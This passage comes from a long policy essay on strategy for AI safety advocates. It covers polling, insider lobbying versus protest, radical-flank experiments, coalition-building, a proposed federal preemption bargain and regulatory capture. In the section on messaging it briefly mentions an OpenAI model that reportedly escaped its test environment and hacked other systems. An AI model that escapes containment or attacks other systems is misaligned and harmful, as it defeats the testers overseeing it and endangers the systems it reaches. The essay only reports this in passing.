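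AI regulation gets more attention now than it did in 2023. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2023. RAi UK (2026) reports that a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults found people were becoming more cautious about AI. *UK Compass*, based on a larger national survey and focus groups, concludes that the public's protective views increasingly shape how people vote. The NBC exit poll suggested much the same about American voters.

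None of these results shows that voters care about tests for frontier models. Someone who votes against a data centre may have no opinion on what an outside auditor should be allowed to see. Even if companies lose the public argument about whether to regulate AI, they could still get their way on the details, which attract less attention.

Messages about extinction may not help much to mobilise the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that years of prominent warnings have done little to raise public interest in regulation, partly because people react badly to the subject. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then said how willing they were to act. Extinction motivated them least, with a score of 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not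 the right first sentence*.

Advocates could start with familiar harms. In focus groups in July and August 2026, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) found a message that worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. It began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups can show that a message is worth testing, but they are too small to show how the whole public would react.

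Making AI a partisan subject could backfire. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Political narratives about AI's economic effects moved people's policy views in the expected direction but made them less likely to take political action, measured partly by signatures on real petitions. The experiment was about jobs and automation, so fear of losing control of AI might affect people differently.

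### What insiders have achieved

The inside strategy did best in 2023. Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* cites the example of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, who repeatedly met prominent safety advocates. His government founded the first national AI safety institute and held the first international AI safety summit. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The European Union's AI Act followed in 2024, with testing and transparency requirements that safety advocates had supported.

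These achievements did not last equally well:

| Measure | What happened next |
|---|---|
| American executive order, 2023 | President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025 |
| British AI Safety Institute, 2023 | It survived Labour's victory in 2024, replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" in 2025, and was still testing frontier models in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but by that autumn the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of the law |

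The order took only a president's signature to issue and to repeal. The AI Act is harder to undo because changing it takes the same broad agreement as passing it did. The British institute had no such legal protection, and a minister could have closed it. But hardly anyone had a reason to want it closed, because it gave the new government technical knowledge that it would have struggled to find elsewhere and placed few demands on companies.

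Safety researchers inside AI companies have obtained large amounts of computing power for their work, according to Transformer. Critics worry about "safetywashing", where a company uses such research to look responsible while building more dangerous models just as quickly. Felix de Simone, an organiser at the campaign group PauseAI US, told Transformer that some people in AI safety still see certain companies as "good guys" even though all are in the same race.

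### What campaigns and protests have achieved

Protests about AI risk are small but growing. About 300 people attended PauseAI's London protest in February 2026, its largest until then. Estimates for its November march range from "hundreds" (Anadolu, *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*) to around 1,000 (Jordan Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). Other events have drawn fewer people, such as a San Francisco rally that September with about two dozen protesters (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

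More established organisations have begun to join the protests. Irreplaceable's page for a protest on 20 October, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and a national nurses' union among its partners. In December the climate group Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people through London in protest over AI and data centres.

It is hard to connect any law to these protests. Outsiders' clearest victories were the local votes against data centres and the defeat of preemption in 2025. Those campaigns depended heavily on people with other concerns. They also only had to stop something, and a crowd can demand a ban much more easily than a particular standard for testing models.

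Older movements show that public pressure can restrain an industry. The 2023 study *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* examines European protests against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, after which the EU approved no new modified crops for about five years. But European shoppers could refuse to buy modified food, and supermarkets responded, whereas few people can boycott a model that a company uses for its own research.

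Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers the example of British abolitionism, which combined lobbying in Parliament with a popular campaign against the very profitable slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, 20 years after the movement's main committee was founded. People who expect transformative AI soon think they have less time than that.

### Do radical protesters help or harm moderates?

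A radical flank is a group within a movement that uses more extreme tactics or makes more extreme demands than the rest. It might make moderates look reasonable by comparison (the positive radical flank effect) or discredit everyone who shares its cause (the negative radical flank effect).

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about an activist group whose tactics were either peaceful or radical and whose demands were either moderate or radical. In the animal rights version, the radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks with blood. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

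A group that uses radical tactics may help its moderate allies but lose a lot of support itself. The moderate group gained support when the other group had used radical tactics, though radical demands made no clear difference. At least in the animal rights experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support by using these tactics as the moderate group gained.

In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) had people read made-up news articles about peaceful and violent environmental groups. In a British experiment about university catering, the peaceful groups benefited from the contrast with the violent ones. In an American experiment about fracking, the main effect was that the violent groups lost support. In *Replication of The Radical Flank*, Kane (2025) repeated part of the British experiment with Americans and found almost no effect.

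The table shows the change in support for the moderate group in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers typically differ. I calculated the figures for Simpson and colleagues' study from the averages it reports.

| Experiment | Participants | Change for moderates |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | About 1,100 | +0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | About 1,650 | +0.14 |
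| Dasch and colleagues, catering | 485 | +0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 455 | No clear gain |
| Kane, catering | 127 | +0.03 |

Kane's result is good evidence against an effect as large as 0.50 among Americans, but doesn't rule out one of 0.14. A study would need about 1,600 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small. Simpson and colleagues also warn that their design may favour a positive result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. In real life, weeks may pass between a riot and a moderate group's petition, and people may remember only that both were about the same cause.

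Evidence from real protests is mixed too. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil, a militant climate group, blocked a London motorway in November 2022. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The survey had no comparison group, so there may be other causes. Dasch and colleagues cite studies in which violence or sabotage harmed a movement, including one that found fewer votes for the Green Party near acts of environmental sabotage.

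A movement's radical flank can affect its cause as well as its other groups. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments in which extreme protests made people identify less with causes such as animal rights. Joly found that people disliked climate protesters who obstructed others but did not significantly change their support for the protesters' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments, and in the second, extreme protests increased concern about climate change.

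The main effect of disruption may be to attract attention. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a British trial in which 2,573 people read real news articles about disruptive protests and 649 did not. The articles made environmental issues more salient to readers. A similar effect would be less useful for AI if the issue already gets a lot of attention, and none of these experiments is about AI.

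The radical flank of AI activism is still small. In 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike, including one outside Google DeepMind's London office. Later that year OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat by an activist linked to Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. The experiments suggest that peaceful disruption might help moderates a little. The possible gain is too small to justify violence, even on tactical grounds, and opponents would try to blame the whole movement for any violence.

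### Does seeking influence provoke resistance?

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he made the argument, thinks the AI safety community has created some of its own opposition. His reasoning has four steps:

1. The community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its actions tend to increase its power whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, places people in governments and companies, recruits students, and tries to control how AI's values are shaped.
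2. Outsiders can't easily check motives, so they judge a group by how it changes the balance of power.
3. They therefore resist. Ngo's examples include attacks on billionaire funding and the rise of an accelerationist movement around open-source AI.
4. As control over AI becomes more valuable, people who are very good at power struggles will join in, and the community's strategies will get riskier.

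Ngo recommends informing the public and designing ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power. He also thinks advocates should care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent, since competent people will notice the danger as it grows.

The first step is hard to dispute, although Ngo accepts that any effective group seeks some power and that AI companies seek a great deal. The third step is weaker because investors had commercial reasons to oppose regulation, so accelerationism might have grown just as quickly if safety advocates had been less ambitious. Ngo also warns that people easily overrate bad publicity. His argument is strongest against influence that outsiders can't see, and less forceful against a mass movement, which also seeks power but does so openly and lets anyone join.

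### Did the warnings speed up AI?

Landau-Taylor makes the harsher criticism that the movement caused what it wanted to prevent, because telling people that superintelligence was possible and immensely powerful inspired some of them to build it. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by the institute now called MIRI. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever helped found OpenAI months after attending a conference on AI safety. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million.

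Landau-Taylor expects advocates to make the same mistake with governments. He argues that an American government that believes AI will decide the future will develop it for military use, as it has done with other powerful technologies, rather than regulate it to a halt. Delay would help only if society were going to handle AI better later, and he thinks American institutions are getting worse. He would rather improve those institutions than try to delay AI.

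The history is good evidence that the warnings helped particular companies to start. Because those companies' systems have become so profitable, it is much weaker evidence that nobody else would have built similar ones a few years later. The prediction about governments has partly come true. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude in 2026, but the government did not take over AI research, and the White House later asked companies to accept outside audits.

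In an EA Forum discussion of the essay, a reader argued that dangerous AI would probably cause smaller disasters first, and that slower development would leave more time to learn from them. On this argument, delay helps even if institutions don't improve, as long as they react before the next system arrives. In a LessWrong discussion, another reader responded to the lack of an agreed plan by doubting that a single coherent safety plan was possible, or even desirable, when so much is uncertain.

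Landau-Taylor also saw no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, a view that AI's progress since January 2025 has made much harder to maintain. His criticism still applies to private briefings that impress ambitious people with how powerful AI will be, but it applies less to public warnings, because few ordinary voters could start an AI company.

### Does the movement lack political leverage?

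Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer, thinks the inside strategy worked in 2023 because politicians knew that they didn't understand AI and saw the experts who briefed them as neutral. By early 2025, when Leicht was writing, politicians thought they understood the subject, and they could look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047.

Advocates then needed political leverage, and Leicht found that they lacked all three usual kinds. In polls, the public supported safety rules but ranked other issues far higher. Neither party had made AI safety part of its platform, although Republicans associated it with Democrats. And advocates couldn't rely on "Secret Congress", the quiet bipartisan lawmaking that happens out of public view, because it works only for cheap policies, since expensive ones give somebody a reason to start a public fight.

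Leicht warned against renaming AI safety "AI security" without changing the policies, since politicians would notice. He also advised against seeking quick victories, such as broad state laws, that could tie the movement to unpopular rules.

This described early 2025 well, but parts of it are now out of date. Leicht saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026, yet many of them campaigned against AI companies that year. He also said that no one could count on a warning short of catastrophe, but several came. California and New York have passed safety laws, so far without the backlash he feared. His point about priorities holds up better, because voters' anger about data centres still gives legislators little reason to fight for strict model tests.

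### The case for a mass movement

Supporters of a mass movement draw a different lesson from SB 1047. They argue that leading companies fought the bill even though it was moderate, so advocates gain nothing by being moderate. They would rather build enough public support for a pause to make it politically realistic. Audits would then also look like a compromise.

SB 53 weakens the first step of this argument, because its milder approach did lead to a law. That law does not include the compulsory audits that many advocates wanted.

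Leicht objected in September 2025 that a movement would be taken over by people with misguided proposals and would link serious organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, has a similar worry about allying with broader anti-AI groups, and cites disagreements over how much water data centres use. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab replies that experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complex subjects. She takes the risk of polarisation more seriously, as does PauseAI US, which tries to appeal to both parties.

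Rogers also thinks the climate movement's many tactics worked together because its members agreed on one goal, slowing and reversing global warming. Striking screenwriters, opponents of data centres and people who fear human extinction do not yet share such a goal. A large movement could therefore win strict rules on the harms most of its members care about but leave the most dangerous models unregulated.

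### When each strategy should work

Persuading insiders looks most promising for measures that are cheap, technical and useful to whoever governs next, such as a testing institute or an incident reporting system. It also suits a fairly united government like Britain's. But advocates need to offer politicians more than a warning, since politicians now have people to explain AI to them.

Public pressure is more useful when a policy would impose large costs on companies and they will use all their access to officials to prevent it. It works only if officials face real competition for votes, so protest is a poor way to influence China's government. The demand should also be simple enough for voters to tell whether a politician has met it, such as "ban this data centre" rather than "require adequate evaluations".

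To win a strong American law, advocates probably need to both persuade insiders and mobilise the public. Public pressure can force officials to act, but whoever has a draft ready may decide what they do. Mark Zuckerberg shaped the White House accord this way. With the same access and a short draft of their own, safety advocates might have got deadlines for completed audits into the accord.

Sometimes insiders should act first. A law passed with little publicity that makes companies report incidents would give campaigners evidence they could not get themselves. Campaigners could then defend the law if a new government tried to repeal it. Biden's executive order on AI had expert supporters but few voters who would miss it, so Trump could revoke it with almost no political backlash.

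If transformative AI is close, advocates will have to build a movement and draft laws at the same time, because they won't have a decade to build the movement first. Preferably, separate organisations would do the two jobs, because an adviser who leads protests against a minister will struggle to get private meetings, and a campaigner who depends on such meetings may hesitate to criticise the minister.

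## Should advocates build alliances, strike bargains or exploit splits?

Advocates can form an alliance with groups that want the same policy for other reasons, strike a bargain with opponents, or split their opponents by proposing a rule that would benefit some of them. Each approach can get in the way of the others. For example, an advocate who has promised allies to defend state AI laws can't then offer to trade those laws away to opponents.

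### What holds an alliance together

The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed a leading theory of political alliances, the advocacy coalition framework, in the 1980s. As Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, explain, it sorts people's beliefs into three levels:

- Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how much freedom matters compared with equality.
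- Policy core beliefs are about one subject, such as whether AI companies can be trusted to police themselves.
- Secondary beliefs are about details, such as how large a fine should be.

An advocacy coalition is a group of actors who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their actions. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected members to compromise on details long before they compromised on those beliefs, so the two sides in a major dispute should stay much the same for about ten years. The evidence is mixed, since researchers have found both stable coalitions and members who defected.

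Conflict also helps hold a coalition together. People tend to exaggerate how powerful and malicious their opponents are, which the framework calls the "devil shift". This makes sticking with allies seem more urgent, but it also makes bargaining with opponents harder.

Members of a looser alliance don't need to share beliefs about AI, as long as they want the same policy. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommends this kind of "incompletely theorized agreement" for AI policy. Its examples include rules on military AI and norms for publishing research that someone could misuse. Someone who fears biased targeting and someone who fears losing control of weapons could support the same limits on military AI.

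### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On 15 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reports that the conference's organiser, the Future of Life Institute, issued 33 principles in March, including one that humans must remain in charge of AI.

Sanders and Bannon both attacked the power of the technology industry, but they wanted different policies towards China. According to Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, Sanders called for a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to regulation at home. Bannon's policy would make Sanders's treaty harder to get, because China would have to consent and access to chips is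 one of the few things America could offer in return.

The conference did attract attention. Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. On 23 September Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and some violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans still controlled.

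Both of the bill's lead sponsors came from the left, so the conference, which had brought left and right together, had not yet led to a jointly sponsored bill. The day after the event, Janssen (2026) had already noted in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* that the audience was eager to take on the AI companies, but that it was unclear what action would follow.

### Do diverse coalitions win more often?

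An alliance of unlikely partners can impress politicians because it suggests that a policy has broad support. But it also takes more work to manage, and members may annoy their own supporters by joining. To see which effect was larger, Junk (2019) studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Britain, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden in *When Diversity Works*. More diverse coalitions succeeded more often on issues that drew many lobbyists, but less often on issues that drew few.

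Research on Congress also found benefits from diverse coalitions. The political scientist Geoff Lorenz examined more than 4,700 bills from 2005 to 2014 and summarised the results in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. Committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters came from many different industries and causes. Larger coalitions did slightly worse, other things being equal, and supporters' campaign donations made almost no difference.

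Lorenz argues that committee chairs don't want to waste time on bills that will fail, so they treat diverse support as a sign that a bill can succeed. The pattern was stronger when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, as they will from January 2027. But Lorenz studied only whether committees considered a bill, which is an early step toward becoming law. Bills that were already likely to pass may also have attracted more diverse support.

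The evidence is less clear for alliances between left and right. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied comments on nearly 350 rules that American agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that included many kinds of organisation, but they did not favour those from bipartisan coalitions. However, Dodyk (2024), in *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions*, reads Dwidar's research as showing that partisan diversity helps too. Unelected officials also have less reason than legislators to care whether both parties' voters support a proposal.

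According to Dodyk's review, early studies found that coalitions had no benefit or were even associated with less success. Perhaps groups form coalitions mainly when they expect a hard fight, which would make coalitions look less effective than they are.

Dodyk also gives politicians a reason to be wary of a united front, which is sometimes a sign that nobody has criticised a proposal properly. In his model, two groups lobby a policymaker and can investigate whether their proposals would work. If they compete, each has to show its evidence to beat the other. If they form a coalition behind one proposal, they can agree to withhold unfavourable findings. They do this when the policymaker has only a weak alternative and needs little persuading. If the policymaker is more demanding, they have a reason to pool their evidence instead.

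### Should safety advocates join other people's campaigns?

Groups that campaign on jobs, children and data centres have far more supporters than groups that campaign on extinction. People who favour joining them argue that the same few companies cause all these harms, and that making those companies answerable to the public would reduce them all. The best evidence for this view is that a very broad alliance defeated preemption in 2025, which safety advocates could not have done alone.

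Leicht objects in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that the alliance held because preemption threatened each member's favourite law, and that it would have much less reason to support a law on frontier models. A group worried about children, for example, can ask for a narrow child-safety bill and gains little by adding tests for dangerous capabilities.

Suppose a children's group values its own part of a bill at 10 and a clause on frontier models at 1. With both parts, the bill has a 40 per cent chance of passing. Without the frontier clause, industry opposition softens and the chance rises to 60 per cent. The group expects 4.4 from the full bill (40 per cent of 11) and 6 from the shorter one, so it drops the clause.

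Safety advocates could stop the group from dropping the clause if it needed them. Suppose they would leave the alliance if the clause were dropped, and that this would cut the bill's chance of passing to 35 per cent. The shorter bill would then be worth only 3.5, so the group would keep the clause. But the threat to leave works only if the advocates' votes, money or expertise matter enough, and Leicht expects these to matter less as more people join the fight over AI. He also fears that other groups will start to avoid safety advocates because the advocates attract attacks from Leading the Future.

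Leicht may underrate what safety advocates can contribute. Legislators who want to regulate AI will need people who can explain how to audit a frontier model, and unions and parents' groups can't easily supply them. Still, the example suggests that advocates should ask, before they join a campaign, whether their partners would risk their own bill to keep a safety clause in it. If they wouldn't, the alliance is useful mainly for stopping things.

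### When partners use one word for different things

An alliance may also rest on a misunderstanding. Andrew Critch coined the term "conflationary alliance" for this in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). Between 2008 and 2018 he asked about thirty people what they meant by "consciousness", and remembered 17 different answers, from introspection to a sense of where one's body is. Most people were surprised by the others' answers. They could all agree that consciousness was valuable because they meant different things by it.

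Such an alliance grows as people attach more meanings to its central word. Its members therefore resist attempts to define the word, since some of them would learn from a definition that the alliance is not about what they care about.

The interviews are weak evidence because Critch took few notes and reported the answers from memory. One reader voted against the post because of its method but still found the concept valuable. Critch suggested only that "safety" might be a word of this kind.

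Advocates can use the same words to mean different things. To a parents' group, a safe AI might be a chatbot that doesn't encourage children to harm themselves, while to someone worried about extinction it is a system that people can reliably switch off. "Keeping humans in charge" could mean being able to switch AI off or keeping a human employee in every job.

A slogan can cover several meanings of "superintelligence", but a law needs a definition, and supporters of a ban might disagree about which one they want. The Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. If "exceeds human cognitive ability" means beating most people at many mental tasks, the ban might cover products that people already use. If it means beating every expert at everything, a company could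 build something very dangerous without breaking that part of the law.

Partners in an incompletely theorized agreement knowingly support the same policy for different reasons, so their alliance can survive the drafting of a bill. Partners in a conflationary alliance disagree about the policy but haven't noticed. Advocates can find out which kind of alliance they have by circulating a page of legal text early. Some partners may leave as a result, but they would probably have left anyway when Congress began to vote on the details.

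### Leicht's bargain

In late 2025 Leicht proposed that safety advocates stop relying on this broad alliance and make a deal with accelerationists instead. Dean Ball had suggested something similar a week earlier. The deal would work like this:

1. Congress would pass a narrow but strong federal law on frontier AI. Ball had suggested turning California's SB 53 into federal law. Leicht thought safety advocates would need more than that, such as fairly light testing of models before release.
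2. The same law would override state AI laws on frontier safety and on some other subjects where different rules in each state would be especially burdensome.
3. Negotiations would begin in private, led by organisations with few commitments to allies. Larger groups could express mild objections in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the bill.

Leicht thinks accelerationists and safety advocates will both lose without a deal. As more people notice AI in their lives, politicians will respond to fears about jobs and children. Accelerationists will find it harder to stop regulation, but the regulation may have little to do with frontier models. Safety advocates will become minor members of a large alliance, and Leading the Future will be able to defeat the clauses they want because few voters would miss them.

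In *The Devil You Know*, a follow-up, Leicht argues that each side wrongly thinks it can do without the other. Suppose safety advocates value a federal safety law without preemption at 10, the deal at 6, and failure at 0. They should refuse the deal only if they think they have more than a 60 per cent chance of getting the law outright. If accelerationists have the mirror-image preferences, they should refuse only if they think their chance of getting preemption outright is also above 60 per cent. The two sides can't both be right, because only one can win outright, so their chances can't add up to more than 100 per cent.

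### Can anyone deliver their own side?

The deal's weakness is that some of the losses would fall on groups outside it. Unions and child-safety groups would lose state laws they value and get a law on frontier models that they never asked for. Safety advocates can't agree to this on their behalf. Accelerationists have a similar problem, since an investment firm that accepts federal testing can't stop Meta or Nvidia from lobbying against it.

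In mid-2026, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, who also sponsored the FRONTIER Act, tested the idea by presenting the Great American AI Act, a draft bill of nearly 300 pages. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and funded the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

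Prominent safety groups rejected the draft, which combined preemption with safety rules. Leicht, in *The Flood*, reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked preemption and did not mention the safety rules. He says the groups rejected the draft because they thought they would get a better deal by waiting, and because they had committed themselves to the alliance of 2025, most of whose members would never accept preemption in exchange for rules on frontier models.

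Leicht had hoped that quiet talks would let groups make a deal without openly abandoning their allies. But the draft in this case was public, so the groups had to choose between the deal and their allies. Secret talks might have postponed that choice, but allies who discovered them would probably have been angrier than if they had heard about an open offer.

The two halves of the deal also take effect at different times. A bill can override state laws the day it becomes law, but an agency may need years to write safety rules and hire people to enforce them. A later administration could then neglect the rules while the states remained unable to act. A bill could reduce this risk by starting preemption only once the federal rules are in force, and ending it if a court strikes them down. Accelerationists would then have a reason to want the rules finished quickly.

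### Did the November elections change the terms?

Leicht expected the elections to make a deal harder, because AI would become a partisan subject and people who understood frontier models would lose influence. He was right that campaigns would focus on other issues, above all data centres. But the safety groups that waited have some reason to feel vindicated, because accelerationists lost most of the close races they spent money on and Trahan is now writing a stronger version of the FRONTIER Act.

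The result lets safety advocates ask for better terms, but they still have to bargain. A bill needs votes from some Republican senators and probably President Trump's signature, and advocates will likely have to accept some preemption of state laws to get them. Advocates who rule out any preemption may end up with no federal law, which would leave frontier AI to the states.

Leicht imagined safety advocates negotiating with technology investors, but in 2027 the main negotiation will be between Democratic leaders and the White House, with safety advocates advising one side. Advocates can no longer decide alone whether to trade preemption away, but they can still say which state laws matter most for frontier safety and what a federal law must contain to replace them.

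Such a negotiation could use what the advocacy coalition framework calls policy brokers, people whose main concern is to keep a conflict within limits and find a reasonable solution. Trahan and Obernolte roughly fit this description, since they belong to different parties and have written bills together. According to Weible and Nohrstedt, the framework predicts that opposing coalitions learn most from each other when conflict is moderate, because people ignore a conflict that is too mild and defend their positions in one that is too fierce. Attack advertisements against a possible broker make the conflict fiercer.

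### How a rule can divide an industry

Advocates can sometimes choose a rule that costs some companies much more than others, so that those with less to lose stay neutral or even help, without being persuaded or offered a deal.

Suppose a proposed law would require two companies to get yearly audits, which cost each company $20 million. If neither has audits now, each would spend up to $20 million a year to defeat the law, so advocates would face up to $40 million of opposition. But suppose the first company already pays for audits and loses $5 million a year in sales because its rival skips them and releases models sooner. The law would add nothing to its costs and would win back those sales, so it would spend up to $5 million to support the law. The rival would lose those sales and have to pay for audits, so it would spend up to $25 million against the law. The net opposition would fall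 from $40 million to $20 million.

A split can halve the resistance, but it can also make the remaining opponents angrier because they now have more to lose.

The White House accord may have created an opening of this kind. Once its six signatories are paying for real audits, they will have a reason to want a law that makes everyone else pay for them too. They won't have that reason if their audits turn out to be cheap and superficial, because a law requiring thorough ones would raise their own costs as well.

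Other rules would divide the industry along different lines. A law that made developers pay for their models' faults could win support from banks and hospitals that buy AI. Rules that apply only above a certain size could keep start-ups from joining the opposition, though the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047 despite its high cost threshold. Investors may have feared that the threshold would fall later, or that large developers would stop releasing the open models on which start-ups depend.

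SB 1047 also shows that winning a company's support may require concessions, since Anthropic came to favor the bill only after its sponsor had accepted many of the company's changes. An advocate who needs one company's help gives that company a say in how strong the rule will be.

Outsiders can use divisions inside a government in a similar way. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht points out that technology investors and populists pulled the Trump administration in different directions, so outsiders could sometimes use one camp to derail the other. He therefore warned safety advocates against trying to drive the investors out. If populists replaced them, the White House and Republicans in Congress would agree more, leaving outsiders with fewer divisions to use. This advice makes most sense for people who want to delay or block something, since a divided administration may be just as slow to adopt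 a rule that safety advocates like.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics often accuse companies that support regulation of regulatory capture, in which an industry, or part of it, bends regulation to serve its own interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it can keep out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of trying to capture regulators by spreading fear about AI.

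A strategy of splitting the industry invites this charge because it works by finding companies that would gain from a rule. In the economist Bruce Yandle's classic example, Baptists supported a ban on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported it because it brought them customers. Whether the Baptists were right doesn't depend on the bootleggers' profits, and a rule that benefits a company can also protect the public. DuPont expected to profit from substitutes for CFCs, and the limits on CFCs still protected the ozone layer.

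The charge is most serious when a rule has a high fixed cost. A $20 million audit would cost 0.04 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, and 40 per cent for one that earns $50 million. Requiring it of both would protect the large company from competition by the small one. A rule that covers only the largest developers, as SB 53 does, mostly avoids this problem. It can still favour one large developer over another, so it matters who wrote the details and whether people with no stake in the favoured company think they make sense.

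Capture can also produce weak rules. An industry shapes regulation for its own benefit when it drafts a voluntary pledge to head off a law, and Meta's chief executive drafted the White House accord. If capture is a reason to distrust Anthropic's proposals, it is also a reason to examine the accord and industry-backed preemption just as closely.

### Spending that unites the other side

Advocates can lose the advantages of a divided field by spending heavily. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that large, visible political spending gives opponents something to rally against. If a few similar organisations do all the spending, critics can describe them as one group and raise money to stop them. The critics may not need to match that spending, because much of their effect comes from publicity about who is paying.

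At the Pro-Human Assembly, Casar and Sanders both attacked the super PACs that AI companies and their investors fund. The speakers also included Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future had spent millions to defeat. The network's spending had given people who disagreed about China, taxes and much else a common enemy. Leicht had warned accelerationists about this in late 2025. He thought Fairshake's methods worked for cryptocurrency because few voters cared about it, but that politicians who criticise AI companies can benefit from being their target.

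Safety advocates run the same risk. Leicht expects many employees of frontier AI companies to become very rich when their employers go public, and to spend some of that money on AI policy. The two main networks already tend to fight over the same districts, because each wants to deny the other a victory. Leicht says this has scared some candidates away from the subject, and that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a position.

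Leicht's remedy is to spread the money among many independent groups with different politics, so that a nationalist Republican and a left-wing Democrat can each hear the case for safety from someone they trust. The usual objection is that one well-funded organisation with a clear plan can achieve more than a dozen small ones that contradict each other. Leicht takes this objection seriously, but thinks more money does little in a race that both sides are already contesting.

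He admits the idea may seem undemocratic. It could also backfire if the new groups were independent only in name. Reporters would eventually trace the money to the same AI company employees, and opponents would then see the groups as one.

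## Could a crisis unite powerful institutions, and would unity be safe?

Alliances and bargains work around existing divisions. A serious AI accident or a sudden leap in what AI can do might change those divisions by giving rivals a reason to stop fighting.

### How warring elites make peace

*Elite Settlements* (Burton and Higley, 1987) examines broad compromises between warring elite factions in four cases: England in 1688–89, Sweden in 1809, Colombia in 1957–58 and Venezuela in 1958. In Colombia, a conflict between the Liberal and Conservative parties killed roughly 200,000 people. The parties' leaders then agreed to alternate the presidency for 16 years and split government posts equally.

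A settlement turns a disunited elite into a consensually united one, whose leaders remain rivals but no longer treat politics as winner-take-all, as Higley and Burton put it in *Elite Settlements and the Taming of Politics* (1998). Knight (1991), in *Mexico's elite settlement*, summarises the conditions that Burton and Higley thought made this possible:

- The factions have fought at great cost without a winner, and a crisis may then push them to act.
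- A few top leaders negotiate quickly, face to face and partly in secret.
- These leaders are experienced, and independent enough of their followers to make concessions.
- They see that they share interests, which often include a fear of popular demands for equality.

Knight adds that a settlement needn't have every feature on the list. That makes the theory hard to test, and so does the choice of cases. Burton and Higley chose their four cases from settlements that had happened, so the cases can't show how often the same conditions failed to produce one.

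The White House accord had some of these features, since a few chief executives agreed on a short draft within days. But the AI race has made its leading competitors richer, and a company that expects to win soon has little reason to settle. Colombia's parties had ten years to learn that neither could win, but if the first company to build superintelligence gains a permanent lead, its rivals will learn too late that they should have settled.

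A settlement can also leave people out. Colombia's agreement reserved public office for the two parties that made it, and left-wing guerrillas fought the state for decades afterwards.

### Policy windows

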